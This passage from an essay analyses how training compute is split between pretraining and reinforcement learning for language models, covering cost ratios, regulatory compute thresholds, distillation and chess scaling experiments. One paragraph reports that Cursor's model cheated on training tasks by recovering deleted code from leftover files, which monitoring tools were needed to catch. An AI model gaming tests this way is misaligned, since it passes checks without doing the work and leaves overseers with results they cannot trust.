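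The highest ratios come from companies that build on someone else's base model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that 85% of the compute in its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The base is Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. If Kimi accounts for the other 15%, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did. But Cursor's share includes continued pretraining on code, so 5.7 is an upper limit on r. If half of the 85% was continued pretraining, r would be about 0.7. For the earlier Composer 1.5, Digital Applied reports that Cursor increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base had.

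| Model | Date | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.01 | Estimated (Ord's illustration) |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | December 2024 | 0.002 | Disclosed GPU-hours |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 0.04 | Disclosed GPU-hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.1 | Tenfold step disclosed, level estimated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 1 | Inferred from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 0.1 | Disclosed |
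| Composer 1.5, all post-training | early 2026 | over 1 | Disclosed, known second-hand |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | at most 5.7 | Inferred from a disclosed share |

The 2026 rows don't include the largest developers. In November 2025 Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached parity, but thought they were probably close. The best recent evidence is about total compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. That limit also applies to their reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show what share of the compute reinforcement learning used.

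These ratios are also in different units, with DeepSeek's in GPU-hours or cost and the others in compute. In its March 2026 cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, so a model that used equal FLOP for both would have an r of 2 in GPU-hours.

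### The price of another tenfold increase

Total training compute is (1 + r) times the compute for pretraining. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten and leaving pretraining alone therefore multiplies the total by

cost factor = (1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining (r = 0.01), scaling it up tenfold raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining cost, an increase of 9%. When the two cost the same (r = 1), it raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, a factor of 5.5. The net gain from scaling up is the gain in pretraining equivalents divided by this cost factor. If the net gain is below 1, the developer would have done better to spend the same money on pretraining.

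| r before the increase | Cost factor | Net gain if worth 1.5x | If worth 2.2x | If worth 3.7x | If worth 4.6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With Ord's figure of 2.2, a tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the value of the training budget at r = 0.01, slightly more than breaks even at r = 0.1, and cuts the budget's value by more than half at parity. The 3.7 column uses the top of the range from the GPT-4.5 comparison on AIME, and the 4.6 column shows the result if better algorithms have made the RL curve twice as steep.

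The 1.5 column is a pessimistic case, with some support from a coding model. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling up reinforcement learning at Cognition, another maker of coding tools. The team had access to a hundred times as much compute as for SWE-1.5. SWE-1.6 started from the same pretrained model and scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. If that means 11 points near the middle of the scale, then with the slope of 1.2 used earlier, the gain is worth about 2.3 times the pretraining compute, or 1.5 times for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The run was still in progress and may not have used all the available compute, so the true return could be higher.

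For any assumed gain g, a tenfold increase breaks even at

r = (g − 1) / (10 − g)

which gives 0.06, 0.15, 0.43 and 0.67 for the four columns. The assumed gain moves the break-even point by a factor of eleven, so whether V3.2 was past it depends on which value is right. But all four values are below 1. From parity, a tenfold increase pays only if it is worth at least 5.5 times the pretraining compute, and none of the public evidence suggests a return that high.

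Testing only a tenfold increase can miss smaller increases that are worthwhile. At r = 0.3 and Ord's rate, doubling reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 1.23 and gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.27, so it is worthwhile even though a tenfold increase isn't.

Savings on inference can also make more reinforcement learning worthwhile. By Ord's estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. If reinforcement learning already costs as much as pre-training, that increase adds 4.5 times the existing training bill. Cutting inference costs by two-thirds covers this only if inference would otherwise have cost at least 6.75 times the existing training bill. At r = 0.01, the threshold is 13% of that bill. Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than they did on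 training them, so a developer with a very popular model might reasonably go well past the break-even points above.

The calculation also treats reinforcement learning as a single activity. In February 2026 Epoch AI observed that much of the effort since o3 had gone into new fields rather than into pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible. Suppose a developer at parity divides its RL compute equally among ten fields. Increasing the RL compute for one field tenfold raises r from 1 to 1.9 and total compute by a factor of 1.45. A compute-equivalent gain of 2.2 there would exceed the increase in compute, but the gain might be limited to that field, whereas extra pretraining would help with nearly everything.

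Even so, many more tenfold increases in RL compute would be too expensive. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. Once RL costs as much as the rest of training, another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about 500,000.

### Checking the forecast of convergence

In May 2025, Epoch AI said that growth in RL compute might slow within a year. If RL compute started less than a thousandfold below the largest training runs and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up within 9 to 15 months. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI repeated that RL compute could not keep growing at this pace for much more than another year.

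The forecast's timing was right for xAI, which apparently reached parity two months after the forecast. Parity is unconfirmed for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek's disclosed figures are well short of parity. Its growth from R1 to V3.2 may have been as little as twofold in eleven months, though it could have been greater because the 10% figure is a lower bound.

There is stronger evidence for the predicted slowdown. Suppose o3's reinforcement learning took only 1% as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If that amount had grown tenfold every four months from April 2025, a run in December 2026 would have used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 400 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. Even if Anthropic's largest models are exceptions, the early pace cannot have continued for long.

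At Ord's rate, increasing RL compute tenfold three times in a year is worth about as much as an 11-fold increase in pretraining compute, while increasing it fourfold is worth only a 1.6-fold increase. Developers could still improve models quickly through better tasks and algorithms, but additional RL compute would add much less than before.

Developers are also returning to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone, assuming that the base model stayed the same throughout. They say that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor had put more into reinforcement learning relative to pretraining than almost anyone, so its decision to pretrain its own model suggests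 that it expected to gain more from a better base model than from training Kimi further.

### One training budget

While r was only a few per cent, the CEG and the net gain were almost the same, so quoting the CEG alone did little harm. At higher ratios it is misleading, because a larger run raises the CEG but also uses more compute. If a model has a CEG of 10 at r = 0.04, Ord's rate implies a CEG of about 30 at r = 1 and 66 at r = 10. The net gain, or benefit per unit of training compute, would fall from about 15 to 6 between those two ratios.

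The comparison behind the CEG also becomes less natural. With o1, it made sense to ask what OpenAI had added to a model it already sold. But a developer that plans to spend half its budget on reinforcement learning chooses the base model with that in mind, because rollouts and experiments take more compute on a larger model. Epoch AI believes this is partly why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Extra pretraining would have raised the base model's scores but left less time and compute for reinforcement learning.

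The boundary between a model's base and its enhancement is also unclear. DeepSeek trained V3.2's specialist models with reinforcement learning, trained the final model on their answers, and then gave it more reinforcement learning. If a developer puts such answers into the next model's pretraining data, compute from one model's enhancement becomes part of another's base. Epoch AI raises the same problem for synthetic data in general, asking whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data.

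### Open weights and cheap copies

When strong reinforcement learning cost a few hundred thousand dollars, many organisations could afford to turn a good base model into a much better one once it was released. Training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3. Davidson and colleagues had warned about this situation in 2023.

A run that costs $250 million is out of reach for nearly all of them. Open weights still help a company with a moderate budget, because it pays nothing for pretraining and can spend everything on post-training. Composer 2.5 shows how far this can go in software engineering. Cursor reports that it scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which tests software engineering in several programming languages, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, it roughly matched Opus 4.7 but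 was 13 points behind GPT-5.5. The cost formula above doesn't apply to a company like this. Almost all its spending is on post-training, so using ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies its total cost by nearly ten from the start.

Reinforcement learning requires work on training tasks as well as compute. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to keep making harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by recovering the deleted code from leftover files, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this.

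Copying a finished reasoning model still takes little compute. Microsoft's fine-tuning of Phi-4 on o3-mini's answers took at most 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of a 10²⁶ FLOP budget, would take more than 30,000 times as much. DeepSeek found that models trained on the answers of its V3.2 specialist models scored only marginally below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

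For V4, DeepSeek replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with a more direct form of copying, on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and a specialist then assigns its own probabilities to every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's by minimising

loss = Σ w_i D_KL(student ∥ specialist i)

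where D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and w_i is the weight given to specialist i. The student gets a detailed correction at every token instead of one reward at the end, which avoids the shortage of information that makes reinforcement learning expensive. But the method needs the specialist's full probabilities. An outsider can get those from an open-weight model, but not from a commercial service that returns only text.

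Distillation has limits as a way to copy another model's abilities. Epoch AI thinks that models below some size will never be good general agents, however well their developers distil them. A developer who copies a model also has to wait until someone else has paid to train the original. Expensive reinforcement learning therefore restricts who can produce a new ability first much more than who can have it a year later.

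### What compute thresholds count

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act counts all compute from activities meant to improve the model before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning is not among the examples, but it clearly fits the description.

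The rule counted reinforcement learning compute toward the threshold, but this made almost no difference for the first reasoning models. Suppose a developer pretrained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then used 4% as much compute on reinforcement learning (r = 0.04) and achieved a CEG of 10. The official count would rise to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold, while performance on some tests would match a model pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about five times the threshold.

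At higher values of r, the counting rule can determine whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For example, the usual formula puts the larger V4 model's pretraining at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training equal to 3.1% of that would take the total past 10²⁵, and at 10%, the ratio for V3.2, the total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, so pretraining alone may already exceed the threshold.

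The EU has a separate test for companies that modify other developers' models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company normally becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. An outsider who repeated R1-Zero's run on V3-Base would have used about 4% of the original's GPU time and an even smaller share of its FLOP, far below the limit. Composer 2.5's additional training, at 5.7 times the base, is far above it. The test therefore applies to reinforcement learning on open weights only when it uses a large amount of compute relative to the original training, and it doesn't cover nearly all copying. The Act's examples include the compute used to generate synthetic data but don't mention the compute used to train the model that generated it.

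Better training methods make fixed compute thresholds less effective, even when all training compute is counted. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

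## How to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

When pretraining and reinforcement learning are both expensive, a developer needs to know which split of a fixed budget gives the best model, as well as how much reinforcement learning adds to a finished base model.

### A first estimate

On Ord's figures, ten times as much RL compute is worth about 2.2 times as much pretraining compute, which is close to the cube root of ten. If P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, the model's effective compute E is then proportional to

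P × R^(1/3)

Let s be the share of the total that goes to reinforcement learning. E is proportional to (1 − s) × s^(1/3), and its logarithm changes with s at the rate

1/(3s) − 1/(1 − s)

This is zero when 1 − s = 3s, so the best share for reinforcement learning is 25%, or r = 1/3. With any other exponent a in place of 1/3, the best r is a itself and the best share is a/(1 + a):

| Ten times the RL is worth | Exponent a (best r) | Best RL share |
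|---|---|---|
| 1.5x pretraining | 0.18 | 15% |
| 2.15x | 0.33 | 25% |
| 3.7x | 0.57 | 36% |
| 4.6x | 0.66 | 40% |

The peak is fairly flat. With the cube root, a developer who gives reinforcement learning 10% of the budget still gets 88% of the best possible effective compute, and one who gives it half gets 84%. At R1-Zero's 4%, the developer gets 69%.

Comparing reinforcement learning with other uses of the same compute is a stricter test than breaking even. Doubling reinforcement learning compute from r = 0.3, which passed the break-even test in the previous section, multiplies effective compute by 1.27. Putting the same extra compute into pretraining would multiply it by 1.3, and dividing the extra compute between the two stages would multiply it by 1.32.

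The 25% share for reinforcement learning applies to whichever resource is scarce. If that resource is chip time, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, then reinforcement learning gets 25% of the chip time but only 14% of the FLOPs.

The estimate assumes that every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute adds the same gain. Khatri and colleagues found instead that scores level off in a long run on a fixed set of problems. To allow for this, the best r can be calculated as the gain from a tenfold increase in RL divided by the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining, both measured at the current split. Suppose r = 1/3 is best when a run has made half its eventual gain. By the time it has made 90%, the RL curve is only 36% as steep. If the gain from pretraining is unchanged, the best r falls to 0.12, which puts about 11%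 of the budget into RL.

The estimate also assumes that the gains multiply, so that a given amount of RL compute improves every base model by the same factor. This is doubtful, if only because a larger model needs more compute per rollout, so the same R produces fewer rollouts. If the gain depends on the number of RL training tokens, and model size grows with the square root of P, the best RL share is 29% instead of 25%. A larger uncertainty is whether a better base model also learns more from each rollout.

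### The chess experiments

Answering that takes many pretraining runs, which few laboratories can afford with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Jingyan Shen and colleagues used chess instead. They trained small language models in three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** Models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The whole vocabulary has 81 tokens, and each move takes four.
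2. **Fine-tuning.** The models learned from 33,000 puzzles to write out several possible continuations and then commit to one. Their reasoning consists entirely of chess moves.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The models practised on about 62,000 puzzles with GRPO, earning a reward only if every move matched the single correct solution.

The third stage covered four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length. Shen and colleagues summarised the pass@1 scores on moderately hard puzzles in one law:

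score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in unseen human games. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP. The equation is the log-linear law described earlier, except that the reference score, f(L), and the slope, g(N, T), depend on pretraining.

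A better base model starts higher and improves faster during reinforcement learning. Lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score after reinforcement learning. With the published coefficients, cutting the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises f from 14% to 24%. More pretraining data also makes the slope steeper. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4.

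The law predicted held-out runs to within about two points on average, but when Shen and colleagues held out all the runs with the 680-million-parameter model, the typical error rose to nearly five points. The larger error is the better guide to how far to trust the law beyond the sizes tested.

They then used the law to find the best split at each total budget, counting compute much as in the earlier GRPO calculation (10 FLOP per parameter per token). The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model does. Within the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. Many neighbouring splits score almost as well, but the whole range of good splits shifts towards RL as the budget grows.

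By the general rule above, and ignoring fine-tuning, a 20% share for reinforcement learning means that a tenfold increase in it is worth 0.25 times as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. At a 28% share, it is worth 0.39 times as much. This rise is consistent with the law, because additional pretraining lowers the loss less and less, while the RL slope gets steeper as more data is used.

The results differ when the model gets 16 attempts at each puzzle. Reinforcement learning improved pass@16 for the smallest model, but left it nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining was often the better use of compute for this measure. A developer whose users can check several answers should therefore give reinforcement learning a smaller share of the budget than one whose users take the first answer.

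Researchers can see why in chess, because each position has a known best move. Shen and colleagues tracked how one 50-million-parameter model's probabilities shifted during reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. The right move became the most probable during reinforcement learning, although another wrong move also kept a substantial probability. Lifting unlikely correct moves raises pass@16 and reinforcing wrong moves lowers it, so the two effects can cancel.

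Shen and colleagues also checked the pattern in mathematics, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. They took 14 checkpoints from a single pretraining run, at 10 to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lower loss again predicted a higher final score, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of tokens. This supports the shape of the law outside chess. The experiment did not test the effect of model size or identify the best split for mathematics.

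### Why the gain is not a fixed multiplier

DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B suggested that a CEG measured on one base model may not apply to another. For example, suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 15 points to a model without reinforcement learning. Also suppose the same RL run adds 10 points to a small base model and 16 to one with ten times the pretraining. The CEG is then 10^(10/15), or about 5, for the small model and 10^(16/15), or about 12, for the larger one.

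The CEG also understates the value of pretraining for a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning anyway. In this example, the extra pretraining adds 15 points by itself but 21 when the same RL run follows it. The usual comparison misses the additional six points because its larger model never gets reasoning RL.

It is less clear what makes a base model respond well to reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and then changed one thing at a time. Quadrupling the model's size raised its MATH score but not the number of points that reinforcement learning added. Mixing in another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, raised that gain substantially. The content of the extra data probably mattered more than its quantity, and a scaling law based only on token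 counts can't capture the effect of content.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that larger models learned more efficiently, but it measured how quickly Qwen2.5 models improved per unit of compute, whereas Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving. Even in the Qwen2.5 study, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model early on at equal compute, because each of its training steps used less compute.

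Bansal and colleagues also found that pass@32 on school word problems rose along with pass@1 when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained checkpoint. When they first fine-tuned the model on one worked solution per problem, pass@32 fell during reinforcement learning. All the chess runs included fine-tuning, which may partly explain their flat pass@16 curves.

A base model can also be too good for reinforcement learning to help. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems of that length but did not improve pass@128, since the model could already solve them. On longer problems pass@128 did rise, provided the problems used for reinforcement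 learning were just beyond what the model had mastered. The chess slopes show a similar pattern, because the strongest models have little left to gain on the easiest puzzles. The return to reinforcement learning therefore probably rises with the quality of the base model, then falls as scores approach the test's maximum.

Using the same base model throughout, the same study divided a fixed budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage of ordinary next-token training on a narrower set of problems. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when reinforcement learning received only 20% of the budget. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, giving reinforcement learning a much larger share worked better.

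### A model in which the share rises and then falls

In November 2026, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, using a system simple enough to describe with equations. In pretraining, a linear network learns from unlabelled data which features carry useful information. A single-layer classifier then uses those features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, the classifier gets a label for each decision, though some labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning, it learns only from attempts in which every decision is right.

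When a reward requires six correct decisions, a classifier that is right 60% of the time earns it in about 5% of attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time earns it in 53%. Reinforcement learning is therefore very slow when initial accuracy is low, and some fine-tuning beforehand speeds it up.

Patel and colleagues searched for the best three-way division of the budget and found that pretraining always received the largest share. The RL share rose with the total budget at first, as in chess, but fell as the budget grew further.

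Two of their assumptions probably explain the difference: the amount of fine-tuning can vary, and longer fine-tuning improves the accuracy that reinforcement learning eventually reaches. For a given base model, a larger budget for the later stages therefore shifts the balance towards fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues used the same fine-tuning recipe throughout, so extra compute could go only to pretraining or reinforcement learning.

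The other assumption is that the later stages can't change the pretrained features, which limits final accuracy. Only more pretraining data raises that limit. The error that remains at the limit falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times the data. As accuracy approaches the limit, more reinforcement learning adds little. The chess law has no such limit because it describes the part of the curve where scores are still rising steadily.

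When the fine-tuning labels are noisier, more of a fixed budget goes to reinforcement learning, whose rewards are always accurate in this model, and less goes to fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues also count the same compute for an attempt in either stage, although a language model has to generate its own rollouts in reinforcement learning and can train on existing examples in fine-tuning.

### Applying the results to large models

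The first estimate of 25% falls within the 20–28% range from chess, but the two are unrelated ratios of slopes that happen to be similar, so the agreement confirms neither. The 25% depends on an exchange rate read from a few mathematics charts, and Epoch AI considers the data behind that rate thin. Other plausible rates give shares from 15% to 40%. The first estimate also gives the same share at every budget, whereas the chess share depends on the budget.

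The chess runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP for reinforcement learning, a millionth of the 10²⁶ that a frontier model's whole training might take. They don't show whether the best share keeps rising between those scales, levels off, or falls as it does in the analytical model. The domain also matters. Loss falls much faster with extra data in chess than in ordinary language (a fitted exponent of 0.68 versus about 0.28). The pretraining games are also directly relevant to every puzzle, while most of a language model's pretraining text has nothing to do with competition mathematics.

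A single score can't represent everything a frontier developer wants from the budget. Pretraining improves factual recall, which reasoning RL barely helps, but some skills, such as carrying out long tasks with software tools, may be hard to learn from text at any scale. If those skills are the most valuable, a developer might sensibly set RL spending far above 28%. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which divides a budget of labelled examples between fine-tuning and RL, looks for a range of good splits because the single best one is too sensitive to the task, model family and training method. How to divide the RL budget itself is also unsettled. Wilhelm and Kao found that the best allocation of the same RL budget often depended on whether they measured final-answer accuracy or used a judge to score the reasoning steps.

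None of these calculations includes the cost of running the finished model. That cost can justify extra reinforcement learning if the training shortens the model's answers. It also gives a developer who expects heavy use a reason to choose a smaller base model than would be best if only training costs counted.
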